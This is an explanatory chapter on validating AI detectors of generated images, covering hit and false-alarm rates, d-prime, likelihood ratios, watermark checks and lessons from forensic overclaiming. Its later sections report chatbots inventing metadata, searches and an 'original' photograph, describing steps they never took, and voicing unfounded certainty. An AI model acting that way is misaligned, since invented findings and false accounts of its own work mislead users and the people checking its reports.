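To validate its AI examiner, the insurer from the previous section would need test photographs like those in its claims, since it would learn very little from a high score on portraits. It should collect genuine phone photographs of dented cars, and photographs of undamaged cars with dents added by AI. It should then send all of them through the messaging service its customers use and submit them with the same prompt, model version and settings as real claims.

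The choice of real items in a test matters as much as the choice of fakes. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested four chatbots on 30 genuine pictures of people, ten in each of three styles. Grok 3 accepted all ten ordinary faces as real, but only five of the artistic photographs and two of the studio portraits. These groups are tiny and the chatbots are old, but Grok's overall false-alarm rate of 43% would still have badly misled anyone checking an ordinary snapshot (0%) or a studio portrait (80%).

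The real and fake items should also differ only in origin, so that an examiner can't succeed through shortcuts such as file format. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe each real photograph, turned the description into a prompt, and gave the prompt to three or four image generators. They then applied the same limits on image characteristics to the real and generated images.

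An AI examiner can still rely on a shortcut when the real and generated clips in a test are carefully matched. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and had nine video generators continue from the first frame of each clip. One examiner they tested, Skyra-SFT, is a vision-language model trained to detect generated video. It receives frames labelled with their times. It scored 91.9% on one generator's clips when they all had the same length, but only 60.6% when their lengths varied with those of the real clips. With frame numbers in place of times, it scored about 60% on both sets, so its earlier success had come mostly from the timing of the frames.

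Some of the fakes should come from generators that the examiner's developers did not have. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations (2026)* reports that the detector B-Free scored 98.9 out of 100 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 60.2 on images from the much newer GPT-Image-1.5. Chatbots' accuracy also varies by generator. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) showed six models pairs of faces, one real and one from one of seven generators. GPT-5.2 picked out the fake up to 97.9% of the time but averaged 82.5%. Outsiders rarely know what a chatbot's training data contained, so the safest test fakes come from a generator released after the chatbot.

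A test also needs copies that have undergone the same processing as the item in question. Gushchin and colleagues put images through random chains of 35 kinds of operation, including blurring and recompression. On the hardest processed images, the best ready-made detector had an AUC of 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the study's own data raised the best result to 75.2%. Repeated compression mainly made detectors miss more fakes, whereas vision-language models called more images fake, including real ones. *Déjà VAE (2026)* likewise found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform in real use.

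Video models trained for detection made the opposite error from those image models. Liang and colleagues imitated reposting by re-encoding clips, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a fake news badge. The average share of fakes the models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Since nobody can predict which kind of error processing will cause in a given examiner, the insurer has to test its own.

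Finally, a validation report should give one error rate for real items and another for fakes. On the crisis videos, GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99% of real clips and caught between 2.9% and 4.4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt. If 1 clip in 100 were fake, the model would be right about 98% of the time but almost useless for detecting fakes. The prompt can also reverse a model's errors. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, caught 85.2% of the fakes when Liang and colleagues asked for a plain verdict, and 5.5% when they asked for a structured diagnosis of the same clips.

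### Sensitivity and decision criterion

Two numbers summarise an examiner's errors. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of AI images that it calls AI. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of real photographs that it calls AI. From these, psychologists calculate *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the *decision criterion*, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

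The formulas assume that the examiner gives each image an internal score for how fake it seems, and that the scores for real and AI images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' peaks. The criterion, c, is the score above which the examiner answers "AI", measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the examiner leans toward answering "AI", and a positive c means it leans toward answering "real".

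Suppose one examiner flags 84% of AI images and 16% of real photographs. Its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. Another flags 98% of AI images and 50% of real ones. It catches more fakes, but its d′ is also about 2, so it is no better at telling the two apart. Its c is about −1 because it flags both kinds of image more readily. The line "Source: Edited by Nano Banana" caused much the same change in the models that examined medical images.

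### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, measured both quantities for people and models on the same pictures. They started with 70 real portraits from a public collection. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each wrote a description of every portrait and made a new picture from it. The researchers set aside four people's portraits for practice, which left 66 real photographs and 132 AI images.

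The human results came from an earlier study by two of the researchers, in which 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 saw four labelled practice images and then judged 20 portraits each, half of them real. The 19 models received the same four examples and judged all 198 portraits, one per request, without filenames or metadata. For each portrait, a model had to answer "REAL" or "AI", state its confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason.

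The adults were right 85% of the time. Accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% for people in their 20s to 65.9% for those in their 60s. The participants were volunteers recruited largely online, so they may not represent their age groups. Fourteen of the models, tested in June 2026, did no better than adults in their 20s and 30s. Five more came out within weeks, and two of them had clearly higher sensitivity than any age group.

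| Examiner | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |
| Adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.33 in their 20s, 0.87 in their 60s | about 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, flagged 115 of the 132 AI images and 1 of the 66 real ones. Kim and colleagues add half an error and half a success to each group, because z is infinite for a perfect score like Fable's. This gives H = 115.5/133 = 0.868 and F = 1.5/67 = 0.022, with z-values of 1.12 and −2.01. Their difference, d′, is 3.13, and half their sum with the sign reversed is 0.44. The d′ values for Opus and Llama in the table are calculated from their counts in the same way.

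Opus and Llama had similar, rather poor sensitivity, but Opus called most real photographs AI, while Llama called most AI images real. Sol and Fable both distinguished real from AI images well, with 95% confidence intervals for d′ of 2.65 to 3.75 for Sol and 3.10 to 3.75 for Fable. Fable mislabeled so many real photographs as AI that its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and AI images, was 88.6%, about the same as for people in their 20s. Sol's was 92.8%.

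Kim and colleagues treat the human criterion near 0 as a balance that the models have yet to match. It is a good place for the cutoff in a test where half of what people see is fake, but not everywhere. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln(number of real items per fake) / d′

With 99 real items per fake and Sol's d′ of 3.13, the optimal criterion is 4.6/3.13, or about +1.5. At that criterion, Sol would flag roughly 54% of fakes and 0.1% of real photographs. So Sol currently flags images too readily for a picture desk that rarely receives fakes, and an examiner with the human balance would be worse. A desk that would rather check a hundred real pictures by hand than publish one fake might still prefer Fable.

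A user can sometimes move the cutoff by asking for a score instead of a verdict. On the crisis videos, GPT-5.5's ratings ranked fakes above real clips somewhat better than chance, though its verdict was almost always "real". Specialised detectors can also have a badly placed cutoff. One that Gushchin and colleagues tested had an AUC of about 92% on images from a particular generator but caught only 35% of them at its default cutoff. It is better to choose a new cutoff on one set of test items and measure its errors on another, because a cutoff will look more accurate on the items it was fitted to than on new ones.

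### Repeated runs, confidence and reasons

Kim and colleagues ran the test five more times with different labelled examples. Averaged over the 19 models, the answer changed at least once for 25.7% of images. Fable had the lowest rate, at 11.4%. Sol averaged 92.1% over the five runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them.

When the researchers repeated an unchanged prompt, GPT-5.4 changed 11.6% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5%. With new examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 changed an average of 14.4% of its answers from the original run, and Sonnet changed 6.8%. Most of GPT-5.4's instability was therefore ordinary variation between runs, while most of Sonnet's came from changing the examples.

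The models' stated confidence was more encouraging. An examiner is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 29 percentage points, but Sol's exceeded it by only 0.1. Sol was also 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, a difference that was close to zero for most of the June models. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average, so Sol may not be right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence. The 0.1-point gap also applies only to a test with many fakes. Where fakes are rare, a larger share of Sol's "AI" verdicts will be wrong, and nothing in the picture would lead Sol to lower its confidence.

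The reasons models gave mostly reflected their verdict, whether or not it was correct. Models that judged an image to be AI-generated often mentioned over-smooth skin. Answers that mentioned it were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on AI-generated images, but 77.6 points less often on real photographs. Mentioning smoothness was still somewhat informative, since "AI" verdicts that mentioned it were right 12.2 points more often than those that didn't.

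The test asked for the answer before the reason, which may have encouraged this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that models judged texts more accurately when asked for observations before the verdict. When AI-written texts were based on human ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol became more than ten points better at recognising that the ideas were human. This supports asking an AI examiner to list features before it weighs them, though the result comes from texts and may not hold for photographs.

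Kim and colleagues' pictures were easier to judge than most pictures in casework. The fake ones were clean portraits from two July 2025 generators, and none was a partly edited photograph. The real ones came from a public collection that may be in the models' training data, and the labelled test images have been online since August 2025. Both would tend to raise the models' scores.

### From error rates to a likelihood ratio

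A validation test leads directly to a likelihood ratio, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the two probabilities it needs. An "AI" verdict is evidence for the proposition that a generator made the picture, with

LR = H / F

This ratio is 0.871 / 0.015 = 57 for Sol (using the unrounded rates) and 1.00 / 0.227 = 4.4 for Fable. Fable flagged every fake, but its flag is much weaker evidence that a photograph is fake because it also flagged 22.7% of the real ones.

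Imagine 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated. Sol would flag about 87 of the fakes and 150 of the 9,900 real photographs, so 37% of the flagged pictures would be fake. Fable would flag all 100 fakes and 2,250 real photographs, and only 4% of its flagged pictures would be fake. The share depends heavily on how common fakes are:

| Fakes among the pictures examined | Flagged by Sol and fake | Flagged by Fable and fake |
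|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 81% |

A "real" verdict has its own ratio, in favour of a camera:

LR = (1 − F) / (1 − H)

Sol called 65 of 66 photographs real, but also 17 of 132 fakes, so the likelihood ratio for its "real" verdict is 0.985 / 0.129 = 7.6. Fable never called a fake real, so its ratio would require dividing by zero. Its true miss rate is unlikely to be zero, and the 95% interval for 0 misses in 132 extends to 2.8%. Even at that limit, given that Fable called 77.3% of the photographs real, its ratio would be 0.773 / 0.028, or about 28. On these portraits, Fable's "real" verdict is therefore stronger evidence than Sol's, although Sol's "AI" verdict is stronger than Fable's. Multiplying the two models' ratios would be valid only if they made their mistakes independently.

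A new generator can weaken a "real" verdict more than an "AI" verdict. Suppose Sol detects only 40% of the new generator's images, while its error rate on real photographs stays the same. The ratio for an "AI" verdict falls from 57 to 26, which is still useful, but the ratio for a "real" verdict falls from 7.6 to 1.6, which is hardly worth reporting. If the real photographs in a case are harder to classify than those in the test, this mostly weakens the "AI" verdict.

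### How much depends on one false alarm

Sol's ratio of 57 is based on a single mistake among 66 photographs. With two mistakes the ratio would have been 29, and with none it would have been infinite, which no examination can justify. Sol made no mistakes in a further run at its maximum reasoning effort.

With 1 false alarm in 66, the usual exact method for proportions gives a 95% interval of 0.04% to 8.2% for the false-alarm rate. If the hit rate stays at 87.1%, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to more than 2,000. If 1 picture in 100 is fake, the chance that a flagged picture is fake could then be anywhere from 10% to 96%. The table's 37% is a reasonable middle estimate, but nobody should use it without this range. Even the correction used for d′, which adds only half an error and half a success to each group, lowers the likelihood ratio from 57 to 39.

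More AI images would not help much, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real ones. As a rule of thumb, if an examiner makes no errors on n items, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 100, the insurer needs about 300 genuine photographs and no mistakes, and to show that they are rarer than 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 and no mistakes. The photographs should also come from separate cases, because ten shots of the same dent are likely to cause the same mistake and provide little more evidence than one.

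This range covers only the chance variation in which photographs were in the test. It leaves out differences between kinds of image, such as a clean portrait and a compressed picture of a car, which can easily be larger. Anyone who puts a ratio into words for a report has to account for both.

### Newer models, text and documents

Newer models have replaced the leaders in Kim and colleagues' test, and the ratios for Sol and Fable apply to the July versions. Desai and colleagues tested how well several successors detect AI-generated writing, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 English texts written by people. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 9,400, and the low end of the uncertainty range is still about 1,700 because the test included so many human texts.

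The ratio is much lower on recent news. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI-written 0.5% of 812 articles that were published after the models' release and that the commercial detector Pangram had judged human. If it still caught 97% of AI texts, its ratio would be about 200. Desai and colleagues caution that nobody could confirm who wrote these articles, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Even so, a teacher or editor checking new writing should start from a ratio closer to 200 than to 9,400.

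Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before AI could write. Desai and colleagues also tested whether such dates affected the verdicts by replacing every year in 190 texts with 2026. The verdicts of the three leading models changed no more than when the same prompt was run again. An insurer could run a similar check by changing the visible date on a photograph.

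Fake documents and screenshots were much harder for slightly older models to detect. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 fake notices, receipts, certificates, chat windows and similar images with GPT Image 2, and collected 450 real images of the same kinds. The table adds likelihood ratios calculated from the models' error rates.

| Examiner | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | LR of an "AI" verdict | LR of a "real" verdict |
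|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 85 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 30 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 17 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 5 | 1.1 |
| Majority of human annotators | 63.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why one accuracy figure is not enough. Its "AI-generated" verdicts are fairly strong evidence that a receipt is fake, although the ratio rests on only two false alarms. But it also calls 87% of the fakes real, so a "real" verdict is almost no evidence that a receipt is authentic. Llama catches the most fakes in the table, but both of its verdicts are nearly worthless as evidence.

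These results depend on a single generator, and Yang and colleagues edited some of the real images to cover rarer styles. For the models that called images fake more readily, they also tried raising the cutoff for that verdict, to keep false alarms to 5%. GPT-4o had caught 20.7% of the fakes with 9.6% false alarms, but with the higher cutoff it caught none. Its worst false alarms probably had confidence scores as high as its correct answers, so no cutoff could separate them.

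People were not much better on video than on documents. In Liang and colleagues' test, viewers correctly identified generated clips 60.3% of the time, but they also called real clips generated 22.8% of the time. They were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to call a clip generated when it was generated as when it was real.

### Watermark checks

A watermark check provides much stronger evidence when it finds a mark than when it finds none. On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone can check an uploaded image or video for the invisible SynthID mark. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reported that the site could recognise only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

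Suppose that half the fakes a picture desk receives come from these four companies, that the mark survives in 90% of them, and that the check wrongly finds it in 1 of 1,000 camera photographs. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. The check would find a mark in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of all fakes, so:

- a mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.001 = 450 in favour of AI;
- no mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / 0.55 = 1.8 in favour of a camera.

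If 1 picture in 100 is fake, finding a SynthID mark raises the probability that a picture is fake from 1% to 82%, and not finding one lowers it to about 0.6%. If half the pictures are fake, more than a third of those without a mark are still fake. A forger who knows about SynthID will choose a generator that doesn't use it, which brings the likelihood ratio for not finding a mark even closer to 1.

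Novak tested the site with a Grok-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace. The site reported that it had found no SynthID and that a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture, but that another organisation's AI might have. This was correct, but it answered a narrower question than most users have in mind. Novak expects many people to conclude that such a picture is real.

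A positive result shows that a partner's AI was involved, but the scene may still be real. If someone uses such a tool to brighten a genuine photograph, the edited version may carry the mark too. The share of marks that survive cropping, screenshots and reposting also has to be measured, like any other hit rate. A Reuters investigation that Novak cites found that Meta's own detector sometimes missed images made with Meta's AI.

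An invisible SynthID mark helps a chatbot judge an image only if the chatbot runs the check for it. Salamon and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments of images with and without the mark, and its accuracy was 10% lower on the marked ones. They suggest that adding the mark may hide some of the visible flaws that Gemini relies on. The comparison was small, but it gives no sign that Gemini can detect the mark without running the check.

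Even when a chatbot is right that a picture is AI-made, the rest of its answer needs separate checking. Novak gave Gemini another version of the golf-course picture, made with Google's own tools. Gemini correctly said that the picture was generated or edited, then added that the original photograph, without Grimace, dated from March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph, and when he asked Gemini for it, it linked to a different picture.

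## How examiners, human and AI, claim more than they know

The error rates from a validation test limit how strongly an examiner can state a conclusion. For most of the twentieth century, examiners who compared fingerprints, bullets or hairs had no such rates, and many testified as if they never made mistakes. AI systems that judge whether photographs are authentic often sound just as certain.

### Claims of zero error

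A 2009 National Research Council review of forensic science, ordered by the US Congress, concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The review committee also rejected claims that fingerprint analysis has a zero error rate, according to the National Academies' *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009). Even if every finger is unique, two people's prints can be similar enough for examiners to confuse them, as Mayfield's and Daoud's were. The committee criticised examiners' use of terms such as "match" and "consistent with", which had no agreed definitions but strongly affected juries.

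In 2016, PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, published a second review. It noted that examiners had told courts their conclusions were "100 percent certain" or their error rates "negligible". For fingerprints, PCAST found only two well-designed studies of accuracy. Allowing for chance, the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the other. The true rates may be lower than these upper limits, but examiners may do worse in casework than in the studies, where they knew they were being tested.

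PCAST also found that the main American association of firearms examiners had a circular rule for declaring a match. Under the rule, two bullets come from the same gun if their marks are in "sufficient agreement", and agreement is sufficient when the examiner is convinced that the bullets are extremely unlikely to have come from different guns.

Jurors are poorly placed to notice such overclaiming. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* cites a study in which people estimated how often examiners err in five forensic fields. The median guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Even the guess for document examination is about 300 times lower than PCAST's more favourable upper limit for fingerprint errors. Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* reports that PCAST wanted courts to refuse claims that error rates are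 "zero", "essentially zero" or "vanishingly small".

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

The largest record of overclaiming concerns hair comparison. An examiner compares more than 20 features of a hair from a crime scene with those of a suspect's hair sample. Hairs vary even on one head, and different people can have hairs that look alike. Nobody knew how many people would share a given set of features, so an examiner could justifiably say only that a suspect might be the source of a hair.

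Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, describe how FBI examiners went further than this for decades. After the exoneration of three men whom juries had convicted partly on FBI hair testimony, the FBI agreed in 2012 to go through its old cases with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The reviewers looked for three types of overstatement:

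1. The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one specific person and nobody else.
2. The examiner gave a probability, or called such a match rare, in a way that suggested valid statistics.
3. The examiner cited the number of hairs he had compared in his career, and how seldom he had been unable to tell two people's hairs apart, as support for the match.

The third type is weaker than it may sound, because an examiner rarely learns whether a match in a real case was correct, so he can make mistakes for years and remember none. In 1985 the forensic scientist Peter DeForest had already objected to colleagues who wrote that two hairs "could have shared a common origin" but then told the court that in thousands of examinations they had never found two people's hairs alike.

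NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that by March 2015 the reviewers had found overstatements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) in which hair testimony counted against the defendant. Of the FBI's 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or written reports. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the reviewers found overstatements in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed. By 2018 the reviewers had found overstatements in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

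The 96% figure, which is often misunderstood, is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed too much. Many of the hairs may still have come from the defendants. A separate 2002 FBI study, which PCAST cites, comes closer to measuring wrong matches. DNA tests showed that in 11% of the matches examiners had made under the microscope, the hairs came from different people. That share would change with the strength of the other evidence against the suspects, so it isn't a general error rate either.

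Examiners overstated their findings less often in writing than in testimony. The reviewers found overstatements in only about half of 1,729 written reports. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is the pressure of a trial, where prosecutors want strong evidence and examiners want to be helpful. They also mention less troubling explanations, which are that testimony is longer than a report and doesn't follow a template, and that many of the reports may come from cases that ended in guilty pleas. The FBI has not published the transcripts or the full method of its review, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

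Cautious wording did not always protect defendants. Cole and colleagues also studied 125 people who were convicted partly on hair evidence and later exonerated. When state or local examiners had linked a hair to the case, 61% of the time they had kept to language that the FBI considered appropriate. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, for example, a state examiner testified that a hair from his shirt was "consistent" with the victim's, but conceded that she could give no probability. The jury convicted Avery, who was innocent of that crime.

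The study contains only wrongful convictions, so it can't show how often the same words accompanied correct ones, or whether careful testimony is as dangerous as exaggeration. But an examiner who says only "consistent with" leaves the jury to decide how strong the evidence is. A correct finding of consistency has a likelihood ratio of about 10 if one person in ten has hair with the observed features, and about 10,000 if one person in 10,000 has it, yet the examiner would use the same two words in both cases.

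### Pressure to answer, and how to count "inconclusive"

Hair examiners had to compete with blood typing and later DNA, which came with numbers. Critics allege that prosecutors encouraged them to produce numbers of their own. An FBI-commissioned analysis mostly blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers. After a complaint in 1991, managers had advised against the phrase "perfect match", but an FBI examiner still tried to say "match" at O. J. Simpson's trial in 1995, until the judge forbade it.

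A forensic laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work, and the firearms examiners sometimes recognise them. When they did, they appeared to answer "inconclusive" more often, Undark (2026) reported. Although that answer can look like a failure in court, where neither side can do much with it, it is the safest one in a test. A test that examiners recognise may therefore make them look more accurate than they are in casework, depending on how "inconclusive" answers are scored.

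Researchers disagree about how to count them. In a firearms test with 76 examiners, the answers came out as follows:

| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 453 | 38 | 0 |
| Different guns | 3 | 254 | 436 |

"Identification" means the examiner decided that one gun fired both items, and "elimination" means the examiner decided that two different guns did. Examiners made three false identifications in the 693 comparisons involving different guns, an error rate of 0.4%. Excluding inconclusive answers, the rate is 3 in 439, or 0.7%. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the rate is 257 in 693, or 37%.

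According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), Dror and Nicholas Scurich are among those who regard inconclusive answers as potential errors, while Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argue that error rates can leave them out. PCAST calculated rates from conclusive answers only. It described an FBI study with 704 comparisons of items from different guns, in which examiners made no false identifications but answered "inconclusive" 97% of the time. They reached a conclusion only 18 times, and by the rule of thumb in the previous section, no errors in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

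Sometimes "inconclusive" is the right answer because the marks are too poor to support any other. But poor marks can't fully explain how often examiners give it. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* reports stark differences in that rate between regions with different norms for training and reporting. In some regions, examiners answer "inconclusive" more often when the marks come from different guns than when they come from the same gun. Some laboratories set a very high standard for ruling out a gun, so an examiner who sees clear differences may still have to write "inconclusive".

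Much of the dispute disappears if a study reports all three answers separately for each kind of item. In the table above, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 37% of comparisons when the guns were different and 7.7% when they were the same, so an inconclusive answer had a likelihood ratio of 4.7 in favour of different guns. A jury that treats it as neutral loses evidence that could help the defendant. Studies of AI examiners that can answer "can't tell" need to report all the answers in the same way, because that answer may also be more common for fakes than for real photographs, or the reverse.

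### What chatbots claimed about eleven photographs

In 2025, the Tow Center put 280 queries about ten press photographs to seven chatbots. Only 14 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer, a measure of how well chatbots trace a photograph's origin. On authenticity, all seven called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. The test included no fakes, so a chatbot that called every photograph real would have made no errors about authenticity.

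Some verdicts changed depending on whether the Tow Center submitted a photograph as a screenshot or as the downloaded file. Switching on a chatbot's "deep research" mode made it less likely to express doubt or decline to answer, but the additional answers were not necessarily correct.

Copilot's report placing the Myanmar earthquake photograph in Moscow cited invented metadata and image searches. According to the report, Copilot had also used a tool that works out locations from shadows and checked US Copyright Office records. The list of independent checks looked much like the thorough examination that SWGDE recommends.

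In a more recent case, an altered photograph showed Elon Musk seeming to balance cutlery on his finger at the head table of a state dinner. Donald Trump gave the dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, and the picture was circulating by the next morning. Someone had made it from a photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) describes what four chatbots said about it. ChatGPT and Gemini called it fake, and Gemini pointed out that the fork and spoon seemed to have fused. Copilot said there was not enough evidence either way.

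Grok called the picture real. Asked what Musk was doing, it said he was holding a spoon and perhaps a fork, and that his place matched the official seating. Asked why he held them like that, it said he was making a casual gesture. When Novak asked again whether the picture was real, Grok replied that it was "sure", because the people, clothes and room matched the documented event.

The details did fit, but an altered version of a genuine photograph would also show the right people in the right room. The finding is about equally probable whether or not somebody edited the picture, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Grok had good evidence that the dinner took place, but presented it as evidence that nobody had edited the photograph.

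Copilot's answer was the more defensible of the two, but it wasn't ideal. The original was easy to find online, and comparing it with the item in question would have settled the matter. An answer of "not enough evidence" is more useful when it includes what to look for next.

Other chatbots have given more technical reasons for wrong answers. Ten days earlier, a fake picture of Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course had circulated. In *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak (2026) reported that Claude listed signs of a real photograph, including natural background blur, consistent lighting and correctly formed hands. Copilot and ChatGPT answered similarly.

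Observations like these may be accurate but still be weak evidence. Suppose 98% of camera photographs show natural-looking hands, but so do 90% of the images from a modern generator. Natural hands then have a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09 in favour of a camera. If the blur and the lighting each have the same ratio, and all three findings are independent, their combined ratio is about 1.3, which would raise the probability that the picture is real from 50% to 56%. A reader who sees three technical findings will probably think they are much stronger evidence than that.

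### Why AI systems guess

Many prompts, such as the one in Kim and colleagues' portrait test, allow only a yes or a no to the question "Is this real?" A firearms examiner who can't tell can answer "inconclusive", but a model given such a prompt has to choose yes or no, and its verdict will look the same whether it rests on strong evidence or none.

Benchmarks have also led developers to prefer models that guess. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nearly all the leading benchmarks they looked at gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right should guess. On a question with two possible answers, a coin toss would score half a point on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

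Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it has to be, and taking points away for mistakes. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a coin toss has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4. Saying "I don't know" still scores 0, so it is now the better choice.

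Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, adopted a simpler version in November 2025 for its AA-Omniscience test, which deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Only three models in the first round scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

Penalties work only if a model is at least somewhat less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and GPT-4o apparently was not when it made its worst false alarms on receipts and certificates. Scoring is unlikely to be the only cause of overclaiming. People who rate chatbots' answers during training may prefer a firm reply to a doubtful one, as prosecutors did. Nobody outside xAI can say which of these influences, if any, explains Grok's claim to be "sure" about the state dinner.

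Explanations make a verdict seem more certain. A language model can easily produce reasons for a verdict it has given, and in Kim and colleagues' test the stated reasons mostly agreed with the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Grok's remark about a casual gesture made the oddest thing in the picture seem normal. Human examiners do this too, as when FBI examiners explained away the part of the Madrid print that did not fit Mayfield.

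### Three faults that need different cures

An examiner may make real observations with a suitable method but state the result too strongly. A hair examiner made this mistake when he said that a hair came from the defendant, when he could only say that it might have. The solution is to measure the error rates and choose words that match them, using standard scales that forensic scientists have developed.

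Softer wording cannot fix a finding that the examiner made up. If Copilot had written that its metadata "weakly suggest" Moscow, the metadata still would not have existed. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote formal reports on 118 real deaths, and all four produced some reports with false or invented content. One of the paper's examples of invention is a report that discusses toxicology although the case file mentions no toxicology test. The prompt asked for a document "in the format of a formal coroner's report", and such reports often discuss toxicology, so the models may have been filling in what the format usually contains.

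Someone has to compare the report with a record that the model did not write to catch invented claims. Software that runs an AI agent can log every tool the agent uses, with the time and the output. A reader can then strike out any finding that has no matching entry in the log. A chatbot's account of its methods can't serve as this record, because the Tow Center found that several chatbots described steps they had not taken.

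Sometimes an examiner answers a question that the method cannot answer. However careful the examiner was, a microscope could not show whose hair it was. The FBI needed a different method, and by 2000 it was routinely testing the mitochondrial DNA in hairs. Similarly, finding the original photograph of a state dinner can show whether someone has edited a picture of it, but checking the guest list can't. The remedy for an AI examiner is to decide in advance which questions its tools can answer and have it decline the rest. For example, a system that receives only pixels should not name the photographer.

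One answer can have all of these faults. Copilot's report included invented findings, a claim that they "confirm" the result, and the name of a photographer who could not have been identified from the screenshot. Correcting only the tone would have made the report more believable, even though its findings were invented.

### Hedged answers and newer models

In the Tow Center's test, chatbots also hedged when they were right, often adding "likely" or "appears to be" when they correctly called a photograph real. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten when it says "likely", the word is useful, and a flat "real" would be an overclaim. But the Tow Center also found firm answers that were wrong, so users could not rely on the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones.

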